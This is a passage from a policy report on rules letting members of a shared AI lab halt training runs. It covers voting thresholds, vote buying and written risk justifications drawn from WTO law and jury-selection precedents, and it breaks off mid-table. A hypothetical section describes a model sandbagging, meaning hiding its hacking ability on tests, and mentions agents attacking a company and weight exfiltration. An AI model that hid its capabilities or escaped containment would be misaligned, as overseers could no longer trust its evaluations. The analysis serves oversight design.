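Orders to pause a particular training run work differently in MIRI's draft. The technical body can issue one if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause needs no approval and lasts until the body considers it safe to continue, though either council member could presumably end it, since each can veto the body's decisions. A single government could therefore stop either a new limit or a pause, but it can let a limit lapse by doing nothing, whereas it has to end a pause by openly vetoing a safety measure. That may deter a government that fears blame for an accident.

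### When proof takes longer than the clock

A justified halt can lapse because nobody can prove the danger in time. The precedents allow 10 days for a trading suspension, 14 for a restraining order and 30 for MIRI's emergency changes. Recent AI incidents suggest that a week would often be too short. Perez recounts that the US government acted against two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once it had trained a filter that blocked the method. The method was known from the start, so the 19 days were spent on a remedy rather than on finding the danger.

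Finding out what happened can take longer. When OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, it described a single system that had gone astray. Technical reports published 36 days later, on 26 August, instead described many agents working together. A board voting after a week would have known enough to be worried, but it would have had the wrong description of the danger.

How often a short clock ends an honest halt depends on how members vote without proof. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of proving a real danger in 7 days, and the same daily chance after that, and that members confirm an honest halt with probability 0.7 if they have proof and 0.4 if they do not. Under the 5-of-9 rule, 67% of honest halts about real dangers would survive a vote on day 7, 81% on day 14 and 91% on day 28. Waiting until day 28 would cost $280 million in idle chips for every halt,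 including the pretextual ones.

A simpler solution is to set a low threshold for the first extension. The halting member could stop the run alone for 7 days, two other members could extend the halt by another 7, and any further extension would need five votes. In the example, the halting member would find two supporters 89% of the time for an honest but unproven halt, and 50% of the time for a pretextual one. The 14-day total is still shorter than the roughly 16 days that made a pretextual halt profitable in the earlier model.

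When a halt lapses, a shared lab could also, like Anthropic, resume in stages, starting with part of its cluster and running extra tests at each save while the investigation continued. The members would recover some of the lost time, and the investigators could see whether the alarming behaviour returned.

### A majority that wants to race

Requiring a majority to confirm a halt removes the halt right's protection against a majority set on training. In the worked example, if four members always vote to continue training, the other four must all support the halting member, which happens for only 24% of honest halts. If five always vote to continue, no halt is confirmed. The halt right would then only delay training for a week of argument. In the Forethought plan, a worried member that lost the vote might instead use its kill switch, which has no lapse rule.

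A lower threshold would restore some of the protection. If three votes out of nine were enough, 92% of honest halts would survive when four racing members opposed them. But the same rule would let half of all pretextual halts continue when members voted independently. No voting rule can distinguish a minority that has seen a danger from one that wants a delay, because the votes split the same way in both cases.

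Drafters who expect a race could give the confirming role to people whose governments do not gain from speed, such as members of a standing technical panel. Or they could let a halt continue unless six votes lift it, if it concerns a danger that the members defined in advance, such as a model copying its weights out of the lab. Members would then debate the definition before anyone knew which run would meet it. Russia and China likewise accepted the snapback in 2015, ten years before they opposed its use.

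### Votes traded for favours

States often reward or punish each other for votes in international bodies. The US cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the November 1990 Security Council resolution authorising force against Iraq. Members of a shared lab could likewise offer aid, trade terms or a larger share of revenue in return for a vote on a halt.

The price of a vote depends partly on how the members split the idle cost. In the earlier model, a member that halts work on a pretext comes out $13.2 million ahead from another week of delay, before any fine. Each member that votes to confirm the halt loses $7.8 million, so the halting member could afford to compensate only one of them. It would need three other votes that it did not have to pay for.

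A lab is most vulnerable to vote buying if its members have equal votes but split the cost of a halt by equity, as in the Forethought plan. A week of halt would then cost a small founder about $1.3 million, so a small founder that wanted to delay the lab could compensate four others for about $5 million and still keep more than $14 million of its $21 million gain.

Opponents of an honest halt can buy votes too, and a lapse rule makes this easier because they only need governments to abstain. A government can explain an abstention by saying that the evidence was unclear. Counting only the votes cast would make abstentions less useful to the buyers, provided that the treaty set a minimum number of voters. A secret ballot would prevent buyers from checking how governments voted, but it would also prevent auditors from asking each government to explain its vote.

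## What a written risk justification must contain

Before members vote on a halt, the halting member must explain in its risk justification what it fears and why. Governments have had to produce something similar since 1995 under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), which covers measures to protect the health of people, animals and plants. The agreement lets one government shut out another's beef or apples on health grounds without anyone's consent, as long as it can justify doing so. The negotiators wanted governments to remain free to protect health, but not to use health as a cover for protecting their farmers. Drafters of halt rules similarly want members to be free to halt work over risks, but not to use risk as a cover for other interests.

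### The main rules

Under Article 2.2, a government may restrict trade only as far as necessary to protect health, must base the restriction on scientific principles, and may not keep it in place without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment suited to the circumstances.

Annex A defines risk assessment in two ways. For pests and plant diseases, a government must evaluate how likely the pest is to enter and spread under each measure it might apply, and what damage would follow. For contaminants and toxins in food, it must evaluate only the potential for harm to health. The difference mattered in EC-Hormones, in which the US and Canada challenged the ban by the EU (then called the EC in WTO cases) on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The WTO Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that "potential"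 means only that harm is possible, and it refused to require any minimum size of risk. But it did not count purely theoretical uncertainty as a risk, because science can never prove that a substance will do no harm and so that uncertainty always remains.

The food definition suits a shared lab better. Nobody has records from which to estimate how often a model in training escapes, so if a treaty required a probability, the estimates would mostly be guesses. The plant definition's comparison of measures is still worth copying, because the lab can often do something milder than a halt, such as removing one training environment. Similarly, under Article 5.6, a measure restricts trade too much if a feasible alternative would protect health equally well and restrict trade significantly less.

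Under Article 5.5, a government must avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection it demands in different situations, if they lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU banned growth hormones in cattle but let farmers give pigs carbadox, another growth promoter suspected of causing cancer. The Appellate Body found this difference arbitrary, but it did not find that the ban was a disguised restriction. It treats an arbitrary difference as a warning sign that does not prove a violation by itself. A shared lab could likewise ask a member that calls a halt what it did when its own national models behaved in the same way. A government that kept training at home after the same test result would need to explain why, although it might have a good reason, for instance that its own model was much weaker.

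Under SPS law, a government does not have to show that it considered a risk assessment when it adopted a measure. The first-instance panel in EC-Hormones had faulted the EU for failing to show this for its ban, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding. It required only that an assessment reasonably support the measure, and it allowed a government to rely on one by another country or an international organisation. In a shared lab, the same rules would help members with few AI scientists, but they would also let a member halt first and look for reasons later. The lab should therefore let members borrow assessments but require them to record, when they order a halt, what evidence they already have.

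### Uncertainty and insufficient evidence

Most halts would begin before anyone had time for a full assessment, so provisional measures are the closest parallel. Article 5.7 sets four conditions for them:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government relies on the pertinent information available.
- It looks for the additional information that a more objective risk assessment needs.
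- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

In Japan-Agricultural Products II (1999), the WTO Appellate Body held that a government must meet all four conditions for a provisional rule. Japan required exporters to test quarantine treatments separately on each variety of fruit, so a grower who had shown that a treatment killed the pests on one variety of apple had to test it again on the next. Japan defended this rule as provisional and lost on the last two conditions. The data it had collected did not address whether a treatment's effectiveness depended on the variety. Japan had also taken too long to review the rule. Its duty to do so was less than four years old, but the missing information was fairly easy to collect.

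A reasonable time depends on how hard the information is to get and on the kind of measure. A lab can repeat many evaluations within hours, so a reasonable time for a halt is days or weeks. The member that calls a halt should also have to state the question it is trying to answer. A request for all of the lab's logs counts as a search for evidence only if the logs bear on that question.

According to Prevost (2005), Japan-Apples (2003) produced the first ruling on when evidence is insufficient. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease. A WTO panel consulted experts and found that ripe, healthy-looking apples were unlikely to bring it in. Japan argued that Article 5.7 should also cover "unresolved uncertainty", where questions remain open after long research. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because uncertainty is not the same as insufficient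 evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, even one in words instead of numbers. A large body of research can still be insufficient if it has produced no reliable results. But researchers had studied fire blight for some 200 years, and the experts trusted their findings.

Suppose a lab has run hundreds of tests, and its scientists put the chance that a model would help someone build a weapon at between 2% and 10%. Despite the uncertainty, they have enough evidence for an assessment, and the members can decide whether to accept the risk. If the lab instead has a single strange transcript, and nobody can tell whether it shows a dangerous ability or a software fault, the evidence is insufficient, and a provisional halt gives the lab time to find out. Some uncertainty about AI will remain however long researchers work, so a provisional halt justified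 by uncertainty alone might never have to end.

The outcomes of the apples and hormones cases also depended on how specific the evidence was. Japan had assessed fire blight from all host plants together, though some, such as nursery stock, were much more likely than apples to carry it. The EU had relied on studies showing that hormones can cause cancer in general, not that residues in treated meat do. The Appellate Body remarked in Japan-Apples that "risk of cancer" has no meaning by itself, but the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes does. Likewise, a paper showing that some language models deceive their testers is useful background for a halt, but the halting member must still connect it to the run it wants to stop.

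### Minority science and new evidence

Scientists often disagree about AI risk, so a member may have to rely on a minority view. The Appellate Body allowed this in EC-Hormones if the view comes from qualified and respected sources, particularly when the danger is imminent and threatens lives. The EU still lost, although one expert had estimated that about one in a million women would get breast cancer from eating treated meat. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU. But the expert had not studied the residues himself, and the studies that did found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly.

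After commissioning more research, the EU revised its ban in 2003 to prohibit one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The US kept its retaliatory tariffs, which led to a new case, US-Continued Suspension. A WTO panel held that once studies had settled a matter, a government needed a critical mass of new findings before it could call the evidence insufficient again. The WTO Appellate Body rejected that test in *United States* (2008). It held that new evidence from a respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the old evidence still permits an adequate assessment.

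This is a good rule for AI, because a model that passed every test last month may do something this week that makes those results unreliable. The halting member should not have to wait for several laboratories to confirm the behavior.

The same ruling limited how far judges may second-guess a government. According to the EU, as reported in a WTO (2008) news item, judges need only decide whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the assessment, not which science is best. Reviewers of a halt could apply the same standard. If they instead asked whether they would have stopped the run themselves, they would penalise any member more cautious than they are.

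### Reasons that run out

A measure that was justified when adopted can later stop being justified. South Korea tightened testing of Japanese food in 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and banned some fish in 2012. A WTO panel found in 2018 that the tests and bans had been no stricter than necessary when Korea adopted them, but had since become too strict.

The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) ruling overturned these findings against Korea. The panel had checked mainly whether Japan's proposed alternative would keep radiation doses below a numerical limit. It had not properly considered Korea's other aims, which were to keep radioactivity in food at ordinary levels and as low as reasonably achievable. The Appellate Body also set aside the panel's findings on provisional measures because Japan had made no claim under Article 5.7. Whether Korea had enough scientific evidence for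 its bans was still unsettled eight years after the accident.

In EC-Biotech (2006), a WTO panel found that the EU had a moratorium on approving new genetically modified products, which the EU denied, and that it caused undue delay. The EU had approved none between June 1999 and August 2003. The panel applied the rules on approval procedures instead of Article 5.7. Incomplete or changing science did not excuse the delay, because the EU could have refused an application, approved it with conditions or taken a provisional measure. Likewise, a member that wants to extend a halt should have to name the missing experiment and the date when it expects the result, not just write that it needs more time.

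### A form in three stages

The halting member could file its risk justification in three parts.

| Deadline | What the halting member writes | SPS rules that inspired it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The run, what the member has seen, the harm it fears and the records the lab must keep | 5.7 (available information) |
| Day 3 | The hazard, how this run could cause it, evidence for and against, why a milder step would not do, what the member did about similar results at home, and what it still needs to find out | Annex A, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7 (search for more) |
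| Day 14 | What the investigation found, how likely and how severe the harm is, and a test that would end the concern | 5.1, 5.7 (review) |

The hour 0 notice should take a few minutes to write, needs no approval, and should never delay the order. Its main use is to let auditors compare what the member knew at the start with the reasons it gave afterwards.

These deadlines fit the staged lapse rule from the previous section, under which a halt needs two supporters after 7 days and five votes after 14. The other members would have four days to read the day 3 statement before deciding whether to support the halt. They also need time to read the full assessment before the vote on day 14, so the halting member should circulate a draft by day 12.

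By day 14, the halting member should have to defend the halt with an assessment if the evidence now allows one. If it doesn't, the member must name the missing experiment and say who will run it and when. Lang (2008) argues that Article 5.7 can in principle cope well with evolving science but that some points in the rulings still need clarifying. A treaty for a shared lab could avoid some of that uncertainty by fixing the dates in advance.

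A member could withdraw its halt at any time and file nothing more. In the earlier example of leaked test answers, the scientists found the leak after two days, so their government would have written only the hour 0 notice. Because the form requires little at the start and more later, an honest member has little to write if the alarm proves false. It is less clear whether the form would stop many pretextual halts, since a government can fill it in with boilerplate.

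### The form filled in: a model that may be hiding capabilities

A model can hide a capability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This risk is hard to justify in writing because the main evidence is a low score, and low scores on dangerous abilities are usually good news. In a hypothetical example, a member's scientists notice that a model in training has suddenly become worse at hacking.

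| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | We are halting run 12. Its newest saved version solves 38% of the hacking tasks, down from 61% a week ago, while its other coding scores have risen. It may be hiding its ability. Keep all saved versions, transcripts and training logs. |
| Day 3: hazard | The lab decides how securely to contain the model from its hacking score. If the score is too low, the model may be able to break out. |
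| Day 3: mechanism | The lab gave versions with high hacking scores extra training to make them safer. The model may have learned to fail when it recognises a test. |
| Day 3: evidence | For: it solves 57% of 200 hacking tasks disguised as ordinary work. Against: the lab changed its scoring software that week and may be marking correct answers wrong. |
| Day 3: milder steps | Cutting network access would make escape harder, but more training could teach the model to hide better. |
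| Day 3: own record | Our national lab saw a 10-point drop in a smaller model last year. It kept training and later found a scoring fault. |
| Day 3: open questions | Does the drop disappear with the old scoring software? Does a little training bring the score back? |
| Day 14: findings | The old software gives 40%, so a scoring fault explains little. After training on 50 worked solutions, the model solves 63%. An early version that also began at 38% reaches only 41%. |
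| Day 14: assessment | The model is probably hiding its ability. We have found no escape attempt, but one could do serious damage outside the lab. |
| Day 14: test to end the concern | After a fix, give the model 1,000 new tasks in test form and 1,000 comparable ones disguised as work. The halt ends if the scores differ by less than 5 points and 50 worked solutions add less than 5. |

The comparison with the early version is the most useful for telling whether a model is hiding a skill or has really lost it. Fifty worked solutions are too few to teach a model much hacking, but they may be enough to bring out an ability it already has. An early version that is really that weak therefore gains little from them, while a model that was holding back improves at once.

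This also shows how insufficient evidence can become sufficient. On day 3, nobody could tell a hidden ability from a scoring fault. By day 14, the members had enough evidence for an assessment, although they could not be sure it was right.

The number of tasks matters too. With 200 tasks of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points. The 19-point gap on day 3 is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a 5-point pass mark would mean little. With 1,000 of each, chance would produce a gap of more than about 4 points only one time in 20, so a 5-point mark is only just workable.

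A model that recognised even the disguised tasks could still pass by failing both kinds equally. Passing would end this halt without proving the model safe, and a member would need new evidence to halt again. A member acting on a pretext might propose a test that no model could pass, so the other members should be able to replace the test by majority vote. The treaty should also require them to set the pass mark before the lab starts its fix, so that neither side can move it once the results are in.

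### Where the template fails

SPS disputes take years. The table below counts from the first formal complaint to the WTO until governments adopted the ruling.

| Dispute | Complaint | Adoption | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Hormones | January 1996 | February 1998 | 2 years | Ban lacked a risk assessment that supported it |
| Japan-Agricultural Products II | April 1997 | March 1999 | 1 year 11 months | Testing rule lacked sufficient evidence |
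| Japan-Apples | March 2002 | December 2003 | 1 year 9 months | Import rules lacked sufficient evidence |
| EC-Biotech | May 2003 | November 2006 | 3 years 6 months | Moratorium caused undue delay |
| US-Continued Suspension | November 2004 | November 2008 | 4 years | No decision on whether the revised ban was lawful |
| Korea-Radionuclides | May 2015 | April 2019 | 3 years 11 months | Main findings against Korea overturned |

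A halt lasting as long as the shortest of these disputes would cost a lab about $6.5 billion at $10 million a day. In Japan-Agricultural Products II, the WTO Appellate Body (1999) held its hearing 46 days after Japan filed its written appeal, which is more than three times as long as all three stages of the form take.

The disputes also lasted longer than the table shows. The US had complained about Japan's apple rules since 1994, according to Just Food's *Japan loses US apples row at WTO*, and the two governments settled only in 2005, after a second case about Japan's revised rules. The EU kept its hormone ban after losing in 1998. The US responded with 100% duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and the two sides settled in May 2009, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* from USTR, the US trade negotiator's office. Under the settlement, the EU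 let in more American beef duty-free, but only from cattle raised without the hormones. WTO rulings normally require a government to change its measure but not to pay for past losses, so a government with a weak case gains by prolonging the dispute. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the US had blocked the appointment of judges. A shared lab should therefore use the written justification mainly to inform its confirmation votes, and leave any legal dispute for later.

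AI also lacks an agreed measure of risk. Article 3.2 presumes that a health measure is necessary if it conforms to an international standard, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets limits for residues in food. Codex had standards for five of the six hormones. No comparable body has set an accepted limit on how well a model may hack or deceive, and a model in training may be only weeks old. Members could agree on a few tests and thresholds before training starts and presume that a halt is justified when a model crosses one. They would still need the full form for unlisted dangers, including sandbagging, because a model that hides its ability would stay below every threshold. A member could also define its aims in words, as Korea did. This would allow for dangers that nobody can measure, but it would make a weak justification harder to refute.

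Finally, the member that has to justify the halt may not have the evidence. The EU faced this problem with melengestrol acetate (MGA), the sixth hormone. The US and Canada declined to submit any assessment because the material they knew of was confidential and company-owned. The Appellate Body still upheld the finding that the EU's ban on MGA lacked a risk assessment. The EU could at least have commissioned its own research on MGA, but a member of a shared lab cannot study a model without access to its saved versions and logs, and the managers who control them may want the run to continue.

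Under the SPS agreement, an exporter that claims its region is free of a disease must, on request, give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing. A shared lab's treaty could similarly give a halting member's scientists access to the model within 24 hours, under the lab's security rules. Each day of delay in giving access would push back the day 3 and day 14 deadlines, and the votes, by a day, so managers could not gain by withholding evidence. A member that already had full access could not use this rule to get more time.

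## Whether written reasons deter pretext or produce boilerplate

The three-stage form assumes that governments behave differently when they must give reasons. Others can check the reasons, so a government that expects to be caught giving a false one may not order the halt. But governments may also learn which reasons are accepted, and then their filings for pretextual halts will read like those for honest ones.

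In the earlier voting example, each of the other eight members votes to confirm a pretextual halt with probability 0.2, and 6% of pretextual halts survive a 5-of-9 vote. About 0.5% would survive if written reasons exposed pretext and cut that probability to 0.1, but 19% would survive if practised wording made pretexts more convincing and raised it to 0.3.

### Reasons for removing jurors

Lawyers in most American courts can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, and prosecutors long used these peremptory challenges to keep Black people off juries. In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the prosecutor had removed all four Black people from the pool at a Black man's trial. The U.S. Supreme Court responded with a three-step test in which the defence points to signs of discrimination, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the defence has proved purposeful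 discrimination.

The second step is easy to satisfy. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a Missouri prosecutor said he had removed a Black man from the jury panel because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. A federal appeals court required a reason that plausibly affected the man's ability to serve. The US Supreme Court held that any race-neutral reason is enough at step two, and that judges should wait until step three to decide whether it is persuasive. It expected far-fetched reasons to fail there. The dissenters objected that even a silly or superstitious reason would now pass step two.

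Prosecutors soon learned to prepare reasons in advance. In a 1987 training video, a Philadelphia prosecutor advised colleagues to question Black jurors at length so that they would have a reason ready if they had to justify removing them. *Batson Justifications*, a handout from a 1990s course in North Carolina, listed reasons to give, including a juror's dress, attitude and body language.

Baldus and colleagues (2001) came close to a before-and-after test when they studied 317 capital trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997. Prosecutors removed 51% of the Black potential jurors they had the chance to remove and 26% of the others. Baldus and colleagues concluded that the Supreme Court's rulings had at best a marginal effect. This result fits the boilerplate hypothesis, though the study covered only one city.

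Judges rarely rejected the reasons lawyers gave for removing jurors. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a study from Berkeley's law school, counted 683 cases between 2006 and 2018 in which California's Courts of Appeal ruled on claims that lawyers had removed jurors for discriminatory reasons. The courts found an error in 18 of them, or 2.6%. The low rate suggests that judges are reluctant to find that a lawyer lied about a motive. It doesn't measure how often courts detect discrimination, because nobody knows how many of the removals were discriminatory, and trial judges had already accepted the reasons in most of these cases.

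Reviewers of halts may be just as reluctant to say this about a government. In the earlier decision model, a $50 million fine deters 7-day pretextual halts only if reviewers catch at least 26% of them. If reviewers caught 2.6%, the fine would have to exceed $500 million.

### How reviewers caught false reasons

The Supreme Court did reject some reasons, usually because they conflicted with other evidence. In Snyder v. Louisiana (2008), a prosecutor justified striking a Black student teacher from the jury by saying he might rush the verdict to get back to teaching. The man's dean had already said a short absence would be fine, and the prosecutor had accepted white jurors with obligations at least as pressing.

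In Foster v. Chatman (2016), the evidence of pretext came from the prosecution's own notes, in which someone had highlighted the names of Black potential jurors. Foster's lawyers got the notes through a public records request, and the Court ruled nearly 30 years after the trial. In Flowers v. Mississippi (2019), one prosecutor had tried the same man six times and removed 41 of 42 Black potential jurors. At the sixth trial, the prosecution put 145 questions to the five Black potential jurors it removed and only 12 to the 11 white jurors.

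Each of the prosecutor's reasons might have sounded acceptable by itself. Stating them was useful because it committed the prosecutor to claims that others could compare with the record. Someone must also have the chance to make that comparison. In Pitchford v. Cain, decided in May 2026, the Court held by five votes to four that the defence must always have an opportunity to argue that the stated reasons are a pretext. A shared lab should likewise let the other members and the lab's managers answer a risk justification in writing before the confirmation vote.

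### Washington's list of invalid reasons

Washington State tried to fix Batson's weaknesses in 2018 with a court rule, General Rule 37. The rule grew out of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington's *Suggested Change to the General Rules*, which cites the state supreme court's concern that the federal test gave jurors of colour too little protection.

*Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection* explains that a judge in Washington must refuse a lawyer's challenge to a juror if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The judge no longer has to find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose. The rule also lists reasons that judges must presume invalid because lawyers have often used them to discriminate. These include a juror's previous contact with the police, belief that the police engage in racial profiling, and living in a high-crime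 neighbourhood.

Under the rule's text, published by Washington Courts, judges should also consider whether the lawyer kept other jurors who gave similar answers, and whether the lawyer has removed a disproportionate number of people of the juror's race in this case or earlier ones. Lawyers cannot rely on vague and unverified claims about a juror's demeanour, according to a state supreme court opinion on FindLaw. They need to give a reason only if someone objects, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bell* (2025).

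The list gives opponents something specific to object to. In one trial, described in another opinion on FindLaw, a prosecutor struck a Korean-born woman from the jury and insisted that all of the state's reasons were race-neutral. That would have been enough at Batson's second step, but the defence replied that one of the reasons, a close relationship with someone accused of a crime, was on the list.

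A shared lab could write a similar list. It might presume a justification inadequate if the member cites only the lab's general pace, a test result the member had known about for months, or suspicious model behaviour without a transcript. The member should be able to rebut this presumption, because an old test result can become alarming when a new one explains it.

The lab should not copy the "could view" standard, however. Most members will have AI companies or a national programme, so an observer could view self-interest as a factor in almost any halt. Wrongly ending a halt could also do more harm than wrongly refusing a jury challenge, because the lab may go on training a dangerous model, while refusing the challenge keeps one juror in place.

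### Two brakes in Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland's Assembly, if 30 members sign a petition of concern against a measure, it needs support from both unionists and nationalists, not just a simple majority. Petitions were meant to protect each community from the other, but parties used them much more widely. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reports 60 petitions in the peak year, mostly because of a dispute over welfare reform. The 115 petitions over five years covered only 31 measures, according to the Alliance Party's *Farry says petition of concern mechanism needs reformed*, so the total partly reflects repeated petitions in the same disputes.

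In January 2020, the parties agreed to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) then changed the procedure. Thirty members must still present a petition, but 30 must now also confirm it after a consideration period. An expert witness in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021) said this period was 14 days and called it eminently sensible.

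Petitions had become rare by then. Members lodged none in the first half of 2021 (UK Government, *The Third Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*) and none in the following six months (Lewis, 2022, *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*). The government credited the parties' promise, but the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had also lost the ability to petition alone. It had 38 seats in 2015 but won only 28 in 2017, after the Assembly had shrunk from 108 seats to 90. The Assembly also hardly met between 2017 and 2020, or between the May 2022 election and February 2024. The fall in petitions is therefore poor evidence that the new procedure works.

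Unionists used a petition in January 2026 to defeat a motion in favour of EU observer status for Northern Ireland. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, it was the first successful petition since November 2015. The motion had no legal force, and the 2020 deal said parties should not use petitions against such motions. But the Assembly had not made the standing orders needed to apply the reform, as SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026) complained, and nobody had the authority to reject the petition for breaking the deal.

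The Stormont Brake is a better test of written reasons. It lets 30 Assembly members from at least two parties ask the UK government to stop a changed EU law from applying in Northern Ireland. On 20 December 2024 the Speaker passed on a request against new EU rules for labelling chemicals, along with the members' written explanation (the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Letter from the Speaker to the Secretary of State regarding Notification* (2024)). Benn (2025) told Parliament in *Stormont Brake Notification* that 35 members had signed the request.

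The law required Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, to decide whether the change would have a significant impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland that was liable to persist. He refused the request on 20 January 2025 and published his reasons in *Letter from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland regarding Stormont Brake*. One reason, according to The Irish News' *Hilary Benn declines unionist bid to apply Stormont brake*, was that Northern Ireland's labelling rules already differed from Great Britain's and nobody had previously said that this caused difficulties.

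Benn had to decide only whether the members' explanation met the test, not whether they were sincere. It is much easier for a politician to tell another in public that an explanation fails a test than that it is insincere. His decision did not settle the argument. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *UK government refuses unionist request to use post-Brexit Stormont Brake* (2025) called it a grave mistake that would worsen trade friction. Benn was also not a neutral judge, because his government wanted good relations with the EU. He took 31 days to decide, and in the earlier model a delay that long would cost a shared lab $310 million if the run had to wait.

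### Explaining a veto at the United Nations

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution in the UN Security Council. Since 26 April 2022, every veto has led to a public debate among all UN members. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly to meet within 10 working days, unless it takes up the matter in an emergency session. The country that cast the veto speaks first. Global Issues' *UN General Assembly mandates meeting in wake of any Security Council veto* (2022) describes this as an invitation for the country to account for itself, but it does not have to give reasons, and the Assembly cannot override the veto.

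Vetoes have become more common since the rule was adopted. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list and news reports from 2026 together show 20 vetoed draft resolutions from then to 30 October 2026, compared with 15 in the equally long period before, not counting amendments.

Russia has used a similar comparison to argue that the debates are pointless. In November 2025, Evstigneeva counted 17 vetoes since the rule and six before it (*Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*). But the period she counted after the rule was about a year longer than the period before it. Over periods of equal length, there were 17 vetoes after the rule and eight before it.

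Neither comparison shows that the rule failed, because so much else changed. Nine of the 20 vetoes concerned the war in Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN. Without them, the number would have fallen from 15 to 11. Vetoes also rose over the longer term. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. (It counts two vetoes when two countries block the same draft.) The debates may have discouraged a few vetoes, but these numbers show no clear sign of a large effect.

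In the debate on the veto that ended expert monitoring of the Iran sanctions, China said it had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Nobody could check that reason. China also blamed the US for leaving the nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, which is more specific but does not explain why the sanctions should go unmonitored.

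On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed a US draft resolution backing Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). Eleven days later, Evstigneeva defended the veto as a "mechanism of deterrence and correction". Most speakers in the General Assembly debate on the veto backed Morocco, according to *UN General Assembly Debate on Russian Veto Draws Broad Backing* (2026) in The North Africa Post, which is sympathetic to Morocco, but the veto stood. By the end of August 2026, the Assembly had held 14 such debates without adopting a resolution in any of them (United Nations University, *The Veto Initiative*, 2024, since updated).

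Some governments see more value in the debates. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025), Luxembourg, speaking also for Belgium and the Netherlands, said the debates make clear that a veto carries an obligation to be accountable to all members. The US said it vetoes only for compelling reasons, which it gives in writing. Evstigneeva, whose own country produces boilerplate, came close to describing it when she complained that countries just read out statements they had already published.

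### Experiments on giving and hearing reasons

Psychologists have studied both giving and hearing reasons. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on hearing them. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one (the experimenter was in a rush), and some heard an empty one (the experimenter had to make copies).

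| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference when the favour was larger. Popular accounts usually leave this out and mention only the first row, which suggests that any sentence with "because" in it will do. The groups were also small, with 15 or 16 people each for the 5-page request and about 25 each for the 20-page one. The empty reason's advantage in the first row was five people, and the real reason's advantage in the second row was four. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people weighed the quality of a reason even for small favours, which counts against the idea that they were not listening.

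A halt that costs $10 million a day is a large favour, so the other members will probably read the justification. They are more likely to accept an empty one when agreeing costs them little. For example, they might accept one for a two-day extension near the end of a halt, or for a halt during maintenance, when the chips would be idle anyway.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the main review on giving reasons, found that having to justify a judgment makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. They must know about the requirement before they make up their minds, and they should not know what the audience for their reasons wants to hear. That audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and about how the decision was made, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

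In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they read first, as did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. People who knew this before they started reading did not make this mistake. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked people for their views on political questions. People who had to justify views they had already committed to spent more effort defending them. Those who knew the audience's opinion beforehand moved towards it, while those who did not know it thought in more complex ways.

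A government that orders a halt meets some of these conditions poorly, because it acts first and explains later, and it usually knows which members want to continue. The day 3 statement may therefore become a defence of the order, even if the government acted honestly. The form's entry for evidence against the halt and the member's freedom to withdraw should both help. However, these experiments tested individuals, mostly students with little at stake, and a ministry with lawyers may be better than they were at both analysing the evidence carefully and writing convincing excuses.

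### What makes reasons hard to fake

The cases differ in who could reject a reason and on what grounds.

| Rule | Who can reject the reason | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Batson | Trial judge | Whether the lawyer discriminated on purpose |
| General Rule 37 | Trial judge | Whether an observer could see race as a factor |
| Stormont Brake | UK government | Whether the change meets a legal test |
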